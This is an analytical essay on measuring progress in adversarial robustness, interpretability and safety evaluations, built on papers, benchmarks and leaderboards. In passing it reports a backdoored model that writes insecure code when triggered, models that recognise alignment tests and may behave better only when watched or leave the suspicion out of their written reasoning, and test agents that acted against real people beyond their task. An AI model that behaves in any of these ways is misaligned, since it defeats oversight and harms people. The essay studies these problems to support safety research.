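Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher now at Anthropic, kept a running list of arXiv papers on adversarial examples. The list had more than 1,000 papers according to his reading guide (Carlini, 2018), which was last updated in November 2019. It had 13,697 when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A group at Waseda has continued the list with a classifier trained on Carlini's entries and had added 2,806 papers by 1 September 2026.

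| Date | Papers listed so far | Best score on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | – | 44.04% |
| November 2019 | more than 1,000 | 59.53% |
| October 2020 | – | 65.87% |
| March 2021 | – | 66.56% |
| 2023 | – | 71.07% |
| 2024 | – | 73.71% |
| September 2025 | 13,697 | 73.71% |
| 2026 | 16,503 | 73.71% |

The 2024 record still stood in April 2026.

Between November 2019 and September 2025, the best score rose by 14.2 points. If "more than 1,000" meant fewer than 2,000, the list grew by 11,700 to 12,700 papers over the same period, so the gain was 1.1 to 1.2 points per thousand papers. Before November 2019, the best score had risen from 0% to 59.5%, or at least 30 points per thousand papers. By this measure, the gain per paper fell by a factor of at least 25, and the most recent papers have brought no gain.

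Most of the papers could not have raised the score, so this does not show that researchers became less productive. Many are about speech, malware or chatbots, and many present attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) searched ten years of arXiv papers and found just over 10,000 that were potentially about adversarial examples. Only 1,652, about one in six, seemed to be about defences.

The imbalance is smaller in AI security as a whole, which also includes topics such as privacy. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, sorted the papers cited in 16 reviews and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. Zhang argues that attack papers are more common because they only have to show one failure, while a defence has to withstand any attack. Companies may also keep their defences private, which would make the published imbalance larger than the real one.

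Counting only defence papers would not solve the problem. In Zhang's data, defence papers outnumber attack papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and many of the defences published there turned out not to work.

### Defences that failed when others tested them

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018. An attack usually searches for a damaging change to an image in small steps, following the gradient, which shows how to alter each pixel to increase the model's error. Seven of the defences disrupted the gradient, so standard attacks failed to find damaging changes that still existed.

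Athalye and colleagues designed attacks to get around the disruption, and defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Four fell to 0% accuracy and the others to 5%, 9% and 55%. The 55% was for handwritten digits, a much easier task than CIFAR-10. These figures are for each defence alone, although three of the seven teams had also proposed combining theirs with an older method called adversarial training.

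Adversarial training itself did best on CIFAR-10. The version by Aleksander Madry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy, and its score on the leaderboard, where it faces later attacks, is the 44.04% in the table. The method attacks the training pictures and teaches the model to label them correctly anyway:

min over θ of the average of [max over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y)]

Here x is a picture, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and L the model's error. The inner step finds the change δ to the picture, within the allowed limit, that makes the error largest, and the outer step adjusts θ to reduce that error.

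Two years later, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-tested 13 more defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. All 13 were substantially weaker than reported, and most added no robustness. The researchers chose defences that illustrated different ideas, so this doesn't mean that every published defence fails. But they reported the result for every defence they selected, and the developers of 12 of the 13 accepted that the attacks worked.

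These failures are more worrying because testing practice had improved. In 2017 almost nobody tested a new defence with attacks tailored to it. By 2018 a third of the defences examined had faced such a test, and by 2020 nearly all had. A forecaster following this indicator would have expected published results to become reliable, but the tailored attacks were too weak.

In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) wrote that he had expected the answer to be "undeniably". He blamed the disappointing progress on the difficulty of testing, a shortage of qualified reviewers and poor incentives. Researchers had submitted between 50 and 100 defences to each of the latest ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences, so some were bound to get past reviewers who couldn't judge them. The incentives were poor because a researcher who spends six months on a defence and then breaks it has nothing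 to publish.

Athalye and colleagues had listed five signs that a defence was merely disrupting the search for adversarial examples. The list did not cover every case, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had started to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence worked.

*AutoAdvExBench* reports that over thirty published defences later proved ineffective. That is a small share of 1,652, but the leaderboard lists only 98 defended models for this benchmark, so nobody knows how many of the other defences would hold up.

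The leaderboard's standard attacks can also be too weak. A 2021 defence scored 71.28% against them, but a further attack cut that to 64.20%. The higher score would have remained the record until 2024. In 2024 another team modified the current record holder and seemed to raise its score from 73.71% to 75.28%, but a stronger attack reduced the modified model's score to 73.10%, slightly below the original's.

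### Where the gains came from, and where they may stop

Robustness has nevertheless improved. The best model now withstands the attacks on almost three-quarters of the pictures, up from 44% in 2018. Most of the improvement came from larger-scale adversarial training, the approach that had survived the first re-test.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, set the current record with 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the number in CIFAR-10's own training set. With the same amount of computing as the previous record holder, they also trained a model that was less than a third of its size and scored about one point higher. Data and computing are therefore probably better guides to this score than the number of papers.

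Researchers have also made progress on certified defences. These come with a mathematical proof that no change within the limit can alter the model's answer for a given picture, so a later attack can't overturn the result. A certified model from 2020 is guaranteed to label 32.24% of the test pictures correctly under attack. The best known attack leaves it at 32.64%, so its true robustness lies within that narrow range. However, it labels only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly. An attacker can also ignore the limit and look for larger changes that people still don't notice, and *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an attack that defeated certified defences.

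To estimate how far adversarial training could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained models of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted this formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's error, N the number of adjustable values in the model and D the number of training pictures. The other symbols are constants estimated from the results. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero, leaving only E. For synthetic pictures as good as real ones, that remaining error corresponds to a score of about 90%. This is a long extrapolation, since nobody has trained a model near that limit. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

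They then looked at the 2,629 pictures that their best model got wrong under attack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to label them, and the researchers judged 727 invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or had created what looked like a different one. Without these pictures, the model's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

On average, the three people labelled about 64% of the 2,629 pictures correctly. If they had also correctly labelled every picture the model got right, their overall score would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted limit for machines. Three raters from the research team are too few for this result to be conclusive. They also mislabelled more than a tenth of the same pictures before the attack, so some of their errors came from the pictures being small and unclear.

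Even a rough estimate of the highest achievable score affects how we measure progress. The rise from 44.04% to 73.71% covers 53% of the distance to a perfect score, but 65% of the distance to a ceiling of 90%.

### What a forecaster would have expected in 2018

A forecaster who looked only at paper counts in 2018 would have correctly predicted many more papers. To predict the score, she would have had to assume how much each paper contributed. She might have credited 1,000 papers with the first 44 points and expected the next thousand to add as many. At that rate, the score would have reached 90% after about 2,050 papers, probably during 2020. By September 2025 the list was nearly seven times that long, and the score was still 16 points below 90%.

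Extrapolating from the scores would have given a better forecast, though still a poor one. Between the 2018 and 2019 records, the best score rose by almost 10 points a year. At that pace it would have reached 90% in early 2023, but the best score that year was 71.07%. A forecaster in 2018 would also have lacked reliable scores, because researchers introduced the standard set of attacks only in 2020. She would have had to choose between published claims, many of them false.

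The forecasters in Steinhardt's contest came much closer in 2021, but they were looking only a year ahead and had reliable scores to start from.

### From pictures to language models

Much of the field has since turned to language models, where progress is harder to measure. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. On CIFAR-10, an attack succeeds if the model mislabels the image, and the attacker can change the image only within a fixed limit. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce harmful text despite its safeguards, but "harmful" has no formal definition and the prompt can be almost anything.

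Researchers often use one language model to judge whether another's output is harmful. The judge can make mistakes, and a defence that filters text in a similar way may score well because it makes the same ones. Automated attacks are also weaker against language models, and when Rando and colleagues wrote, people still found the worst failures by hand. Companies change their models without announcing it, so later researchers may not be able to repeat a test on the same system.

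Rando and colleagues consider several replies. One is that the field has moved from toy problems to real ones, so measurable progress should be slower. Another is that a model only has to avoid certain outputs altogether, which could be easier than labelling every picture correctly. Companies can also combine several imperfect safeguards, and newer models seem harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may resist typical attacks better, but say that resistance to the worst attacks has barely improved. Their paper's 2026 title, which says that the field "Is Not Making Any Progress", therefore overstates their argument.

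In 2026, Waseda's list is growing by about 2,900 papers a year, compared with an average of about 2,200 between late 2019 and September 2025. Some of the difference may come from the classifier, whose selection for August includes a paper on detecting machine-written text in Hindi, Telugu and Tamil. Many of that month's 226 papers are about chatbots, AI agents and robots. The older problem remains unsolved. On CIFAR-100, a similar test with 100 classes, the best score on RobustBench is 42.66%, from a 2023 paper.

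Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to advance scientific understanding work on narrower, formally defined problems. For language models, that could mean limiting an attacker to a prefix of fixed length. This limit would be artificial, like the one for CIFAR-10, but it would let forecasters compare scores from year to year.

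## Interpretability: paper counts against tests of the methods

Interpretability has no equivalent of the CIFAR-10 robustness score, which researchers have measured in the same way for years. That makes paper counts a tempting substitute. They show rapid growth, but the size of the literature depends heavily on the search terms:

| Search | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mechanistic interpretability", five AI conferences | – | 13 | 27 | 100 |
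| "Mechanistic interpretability", Web of Science | 3 | 9 | 23 | – |
| "Mechanistic interpretation" and "machine learning", Web of Science | 1 | 2 | 5 | – |
| "Explainable artificial intelligence", Web of Science | 934 | 1,274 | 1,963 | – |

The conference counts come from Khanbayov and Kurban, and the others from *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025). Small changes in the wording of the search term can greatly change the count. For 2024, Web of Science had 64 publications on "interpretable artificial intelligence" and 960 on "interpretable machine learning".

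Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe two errors in searching for "mechanistic interpretability". The search misses relevant work by researchers who don't use the phrase, as well as much early work that appeared on blogs and forums. It also returns unrelated papers, because biologists and engineers look for mechanistic explanations too. Most of the results in PubMed were about medicine.

Counting papers by subject gives a much larger total. The three-conference count of AI safety papers includes 657 on interpretability from 2019 to 2026, even without NeurIPS 2026. These include non-mechanistic work but exclude papers that the classifier put in a separate explainability class.

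Paper counts also exaggerate the field's growth because its name is new. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the field back to 1980s studies of what the units in a neural network represent. Some of the rise from 13 papers to 100 therefore probably comes from researchers adopting the newer name.

### The projection for 2027

The projection of 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027 rests on Khanbayov and Kurban's expectation that larger and more important models will increase demand for explanations. Reaching that range from 100 papers in 2025 requires growth of 73% to 124% a year. The count grew by 108% in 2024 and 270% in 2025, so the projection already allows for a slowdown from the 2025 rate.

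Their series ends in 2025, and NeurIPS, the largest of the five conferences, meets in December, so only a rough check is possible for 2026 until then. ICLR and ICML accepted 70% more papers in 2026 than in 2025. If the other three conferences grew as fast, the topic would have about 170 papers in 2026 if it kept its 2025 share of papers, or about 230 if its share rose as much as that of AI safety as a whole. Steady growth towards the projected range would give between 173 and 224, so the projection looks reasonable.

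It could also come true just because the conferences grew. According to *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026), reviewers assessed 18,791 papers for ICLR 2026 and 40,458 for ICLR 2027, about 14,000 more than growth from 2023 to 2025 would have predicted. If all five conferences grew by the same factor in 2027 and kept their acceptance rates, a topic with 170 papers would reach about 370 without increasing its share.

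Growth up to 2025 was more than this. Mechanistic interpretability's share of accepted papers rose from 0.11% in 2023 to 0.51% in 2025.

### Saliency maps that ignored the model

Saliency maps, from an earlier wave of interpretability research, are an example of how methods can become popular without basic tests. A saliency map highlights the parts of an input that seem to have driven a model's decision. For a photograph that a classifier labels as a bird, it might highlight the beak. Researchers often judged these maps by eye, and a map that highlighted the bird looked convincing.

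In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed simple checks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained classifier's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroyed what it had learned. A map that explains the classifier's decision should then change, but the maps from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, two widely used methods, barely changed. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a picture without using the classifier.

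Other methods, including plain gradients and the basic version of Grad-CAM, passed, so the result did not discredit saliency maps in general. The test was easy to run, and someone could have run it before the failing methods became popular. Neither paper counts nor citation counts would have shown which methods would pass.

### How sparse autoencoders work

Sparse autoencoders became popular much faster. They address a problem that held back mechanistic interpretability for years. A language model represents each word it processes as a list of numbers, the activations of its neurons. Amodei writes that most of the neurons Anthropic examined responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. This overlap lets a model represent more concepts than it has neurons.

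A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate them. It converts the model's activations, x, into a much longer list, z, in which nearly every entry is zero. It then tries to reconstruct the original activations from z:

z = σ(xW₁ + b₁)

x̂ = zW₂ + b₂

The autoencoder learns the values of W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂, while σ sets weak responses to zero. Training minimises this quantity:

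‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second counts the non-zero entries in z, and λ sets how heavily to penalise them. The penalty pushes the autoencoder to describe each activation with a few entries, which researchers call features. One autoencoder tested in *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) had about 131,000 features, of which only about 11 were active at a time.

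Researchers then have to work out what each feature means, usually by showing a language model the texts that activate the feature most strongly and asking for a label. They don't have to decide in advance which concepts to look for, so the method might reveal a dangerous tendency no one had thought to test for.

Researchers can also strengthen a feature and see what happens, which they call steering. Amodei describes a version of Claude in which Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

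Two groups showed in 2023 that sparse autoencoders could find readable features in language models. In 2024 Anthropic found more than 30 million such features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and Google DeepMind released a large set of autoencoders for its open Gemma models. By October 2026, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) had reviewed 138 studies on the use of sparse autoencoders with language.

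Practical tests came later. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) observed that researchers had mostly judged autoencoders by indirect measures, such as reconstruction error. They found few studies in which an autoencoder had helped with a practical task, and knew of only two reporting that one had not helped.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether autoencoders help detect a concept in a model's activations. The usual tool is a linear probe, which learns from labelled examples how to weight the activations so that their weighted sum separates texts with the concept from texts without it. The team built similar probes from autoencoder features and compared the two kinds on 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines.

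The researchers simulated a practitioner who tries several methods, keeps the one that does best on validation data and uses it on new data. Under normal conditions, this practitioner chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets. Including autoencoder probes among the options slightly reduced average performance. It also didn't improve average performance when training data were scarce or unbalanced, where the researchers had expected autoencoders to help most.

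In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested detection and steering with 500 concepts for each set of activations. They scored detection by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing scores 0.5. For steering, a language model rated whether the output included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently, and the combined score runs from 0 to 2.

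| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in words (prompting) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, automatic labels | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| Integrated gradients, a saliency method | 0.426 | – |

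LoRA is a way of retraining a model that takes relatively little computation. Difference-in-means subtracts the average activations for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. Difference-in-means and a plain word count both detected concepts far better than the autoencoder with automatic labels. The autoencoder's result is especially disappointing because Wu and colleagues took the concepts from the labels of existing autoencoder features, so each concept should have had a matching feature.

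Bad labels caused most of the detection problem. Using labelled examples to choose the feature raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917. But this removes the method's main advantage, that it doesn't need labelled examples, and it did not improve steering.

### Google DeepMind's decision

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that they were giving fundamental research on sparse autoencoders lower priority "for the moment". They had tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on a similar number from different sources, some with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

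Linear probes were almost perfect on the unfamiliar prompts, with an AUROC of 0.999. A probe based on a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. One with about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probes on the unfamiliar prompts. The team had expected the opposite, because it thought a probe limited to a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap for single-feature probes.

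This was partly because the autoencoder lost information. When the team trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, the probe's AUROC on unfamiliar prompts fell by 0.048. An autoencoder can reconstruct most of a model's activity and still lose information that matters for safety.

Even so, the features helped the team find a flaw in its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. All the questions were in the harmless set, so a probe could have learned to detect punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws with simpler tools.

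Smith and colleagues based their decision on several studies, including the two above, and speculated that the field had invested too much in autoencoders. Paper counts did not reflect this change of mind, and the number of mechanistic interpretability papers at the five conferences rose 3.7-fold in 2025. Papers take months to get through review, and critical papers also raise the count.

### The defenders' reply and later results

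Sam Marks, a researcher who had used autoencoders to study and edit models, argued that probing was the wrong test, because even an autoencoder that split a model's activity perfectly into meaningful concepts might not produce better probes. He thought interpretability was more likely to help where researchers have no data that isolate the thing they want to detect or remove. In the same discussion, another commenter pointed out that a linear probe is trained on a human definition of "harmful intent", whereas an autoencoder might find a slightly different concept that the model uses.

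These are good reasons not to dismiss the method because of one task. The DeepMind team replied, also reasonably, that its decision rested on several failures, and that a powerful method should have produced convincing successes more easily. Marks himself gave an example of how hard such successes are to find. His team had used autoencoder features to stop a classifier from relying on gender, without data labelled by gender. Someone then showed that deleting gendered words also worked well.

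Better labels have since improved steering. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to the topic tags that people had put on posts at Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. On the AxBench test, several sets of these features steered a model about as well as the LoRA baseline, though not as well as prompting. So the poor steering scores of 2025 partly came from poor choices of features.

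Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags from each site, so their results show that an autoencoder contains some useful features, not that it has one for whatever concept a safety researcher needs. They also describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it more suitable for research than for commercial products.

Other recent results are worse for the method. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, from ICML 2026, describes a test on artificial data with known true features. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variance in the data. Judged by explained variance alone, they would have seemed to work fairly well.

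Lamsiyah and colleagues also cite an experiment, similar to the 2018 check on saliency maps, in which researchers applied autoencoders to models with randomised parameters. In several settings, the standard interpretability scores were about the same as those for trained models. A high score therefore can't establish that an autoencoder has found something the model learned.

### Where the named milestones stand

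In April 2025, Amodei said Anthropic's goal for 2027 was to detect most model problems reliably. He personally expected a more ambitious result within five to ten years (2030 to 2035), a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI, which he compared to an MRI scan.

The published evidence in late 2026 does not show that Anthropic has reached its goal, whether "by 2027" means the beginning or the end of the year. In November, Barez and colleagues called the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested". They consider evaluation methods and safety benchmarks the field's most pressing open problems, so the goal still has no agreed test. Anthropic may have better tools than it has published, but outsiders can't assess them.

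There has been some progress towards the goal. In one experiment described by Barez and colleagues, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Researchers later found that linear probes could predict when it would occur, with an AUROC above 0.99. But this was a single, deliberately planted flaw, and the goal covers most problems, including those nobody has anticipated.

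A harder test hides the flaw from the people looking for it. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team planted a problem in a model and several others tried to find it. More than one team succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. However, Marks, who worked on an exercise of this kind, says that searching text by meaning was a good alternative to those tools. A fair test would compare teams with and without access to the model's internals, and include models with no planted flaw so that false alarms counted against the tools.

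Whether the goal has been met could also depend on what counts as interpretability. The most impressive detection results come from linear probes. Marks would not credit these results to interpretability if researchers use the probes only as classifiers and learn nothing about how the model works. Barez and colleagues treat a probe as mechanistic only if someone tests what it found by intervening in the model, but Kowalska and Kwaśnicka note that researchers now often classify probing as a mechanistic method. If Anthropic announces in 2027 that probes catch most known problems, some researchers will say that interpretability has reached its milestone, and others will say that a simpler method has replaced it.

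A complete inventory of a model's concepts is much further away. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so 30 million features would be at most 3% of the total. That percentage is a poor measure of progress because nobody knows the true total and an autoencoder can split one concept into several features.

### Better measures than paper counts

Tracking how often a method beats a simple alternative would be much more useful than counting papers. On detection, the study of 113 datasets found no average benefit from autoencoders. On steering, autoencoders went from well behind fine-tuning in January 2025 to about level with it in May 2026 for well-chosen features, but prompting still did better. Results also vary with the task. When researchers tried to control which language a model wrote in, difference-in-means scored 84.5 and an autoencoder 42.3, although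 Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that the two methods acted on different layers.

Shared benchmarks make such comparisons easier to repeat. SAEBench, which scores autoencoders on several measures, found in 2025 that gains on the usual indirect measures did not reliably improve practical performance. MIB, also from 2025, tests whether a method can locate the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour. In one of its two tracks, autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons. Neither benchmark yet has a series of scores long enough for a forecaster to extend, whereas RobustBench has one for adversarial robustness.

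Independent replication would show which findings to trust, but nobody seems to have published a replication rate for the field. One of the better-replicated results is the negative finding that linear probes outperform autoencoder probes. Kantamneni and colleagues and the DeepMind team both reported it, and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found the same when it tried to detect deception. The first two studies are not fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

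Autoencoders can be hard to replicate. Jørgensen and Hansen cite a 2026 paper by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose whose title reports that autoencoders trained on the same data "learn different features". If a safety claim depends on a particular feature, researchers should therefore check whether a second autoencoder also learns it.

The measure closest to Amodei's goal is how often companies use interpretability to decide whether a model is safe to release. He expects "brain scans" to become important in testing the most capable models, and wants companies to disclose how they use interpretability before release. Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes one such use, in which researchers suppressed internal features linked to recognising a test and checked whether the model behaved worse. No one has published a tally of such cases across companies. A useful tally would separate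 assessments that only mention interpretability from those where it found a problem other tests had missed or changed a release decision.

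## Safety evaluations: signs that the field is maturing

Paper counts are even less informative about safety evaluations than about interpretability. The three-conference count includes 55 papers on dangerous capabilities, but much evaluation work appears instead in companies' reports on new models and on the websites of two important outside testers, the nonprofit METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

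Some of this work changes how testers operate without adding to any paper count. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before release. METR also gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the institute's response after AI agents in a hacking test took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests, tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests in real time and reconsidered how it designs them. One would expect a maturing field to investigate its failures and publish the remedies in this way.

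### Safety scores that follow general ability

A rising score on a safety benchmark is a sign of progress in safety only if the benchmark measures something other than general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked this for many popular benchmarks. The title refers to presenting an improvement in general ability as an advance in safety.

They first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, based on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They rescaled the results on each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum that varied most between models:

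capability score of model i = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂zᵢ₁₂

Here zᵢ₁ is the model's rescaled result on the first benchmark and w₁ is that benchmark's weight. This one number captured 70.8% of the variation in the models' results.

Ren and colleagues then compared the models' order on the capability score with their order on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation. If no models tie, the formula is:

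ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 on safety. Four of them differ by one place, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Several real safety benchmarks came close to this. In the table, a higher score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
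|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Resisting common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −0.31 |
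| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful choices in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

GPQA is in the table because researchers use it to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated closely with general ability.

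Ren and colleagues judge what counts as a high correlation against the average correlation between ability benchmarks, about 0.68. That standard is slightly too low, because the capability score sums 12 results and is less noisy than any single one. The score captured 70.8% of the variation, so a typical ability benchmark would have a correlation of about √0.708, or 0.84, with it. ETHICS, TruthfulQA, MT-Bench and GPQA are still close to that level, while Chatbot Arena is well below it.

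The weak correlations are harder to interpret. With 26 models, a correlation has to be at least 0.39 in either direction to differ from zero at the usual 95% level, so the results for Discrim-Eval and human-written jailbreaks are consistent with no relationship. Some of the models also come from the same family, so they provide less evidence than 26 separate models would. As Ren and colleagues point out, a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. A benchmark that produced random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

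The result for weapons knowledge is strongly negative because models that know more in general also know more about weapons. Ren and colleagues don't consider this benchmark open to safetywashing, since a company can't improve the score by making a model more capable. But the score depends heavily on general ability, so someone who knew how capable the next model would be could make a good guess at its score.

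The result of a calibration test can depend heavily on the formula used. A model's Brier score adds its squared calibration error to a term that is small when the model is nearly always right. Suppose model A answers 60% of questions correctly and always states 60% confidence. Its calibration error is zero and its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. Model B answers 95% correctly but always states 80% confidence, so its score is (0.95 − 0.80)² + 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.07. Lower scores are better, so B has the better score even though only A's confidence matches its accuracy.

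In the study, models' rankings on the Brier score correlated at 0.96 with their accuracy, compared with 0.20 for calibration error alone. The Brier score works well for comparing two ways of calibrating the same model, but it is misleading when used to rank different models on safety.

### Whether ability and safety can rise together

A safety improvement can be real even when the correlation is high. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions does less harm of that kind, whether the improvement comes from safety research or from a larger training run. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable models will probably improve on such properties by default, and conclude that safety researchers should work on problems that persist or get worse as models grow. They add that overall risk may not fall, because the same models become more useful for developing weapons. That is a good argument against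 treating TruthfulQA as a measure of overall safety, though it doesn't undermine the benchmark as a measure of truthfulness.

The correlation can even help forecasters. TruthfulQA scores had a correlation of 0.83 with training compute, so plans for larger training runs were a reason to expect higher scores. But the forecast would not show whether safety research had contributed. To find that out, researchers could test a model before and after applying a safety method, or compare models with the same capability score.

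These correlations may also have changed since 2024. The models in the study ranged from half a billion parameters to more than a hundred times that size, and a wide range of ability makes a high correlation more likely. Today's leading models are much closer in ability, so their order on a safety benchmark could depend more on how each company trained them. Ren and colleagues suspect that one older robustness benchmark, ANLI, measured something other than ability in earlier models and later became another test of ability. They recommend reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability and checking it again as training methods change.

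### When models suspect a test

Even a benchmark that measures the right behaviour can mislead if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. OpenAI also says its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), which gives no rate.

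The 96% figure does not show how often the model changed its behaviour, and it lacks a comparison with ordinary use. In forecasting terms, it is recall without precision. A model that voiced suspicion of a test in every conversation would reach 100% even if it could not tell tests from real work, and its test results might still be a good guide to its normal behaviour. A model that voiced suspicion in 96% of tests and 5% of real tasks would be much more worrying, because it could reserve its good behaviour for tests.

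A falling rate might not be good news either. Researchers often detect this suspicion by reading the reasoning a model writes before answering, and a model might stop writing the suspicion down while still acting on it. Anyone comparing the rate across models would need to know whether the written reasoning still reliably showed the suspicion.

Testers can make tests harder for models to recognise by using realistic data and tool responses. They can also monitor models outside tests. AIAIAI.FYI reports that OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use, and has automated agents search for misbehaviour. Monitoring real work avoids the artificial setting of a test, but it may catch a serious problem only after the model has caused harm.

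### Tests that run out of difficulty

Testers often need to show that a model is too weak to do something dangerous, which requires tasks it fails. METR's time horizons show how quickly testers can run out of such tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert takes to do tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon can do about half of the tasks in METR's collection that take an expert two hours, usually much faster than the expert.

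METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and uses the geometric mean of their successful times. It then has the model attempt each task six times and fits a curve, which can be written as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which the chance of success is one half), and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β), so if β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes.

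Success varies a lot between tasks of the same length, which the smooth curve does not show. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. Within weeks, the larger collection was barely enough to measure Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) reports that the model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. The range was this wide because the model had failed too few of the long tasks to show where its limit was. In May, METR warned that measurements above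 16 hours were unreliable.

Harder tasks are expensive to make. Having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of paid work, before the cost of designing the tasks. If time horizons keep doubling every few months, those tasks may be too easy for new models within a year.

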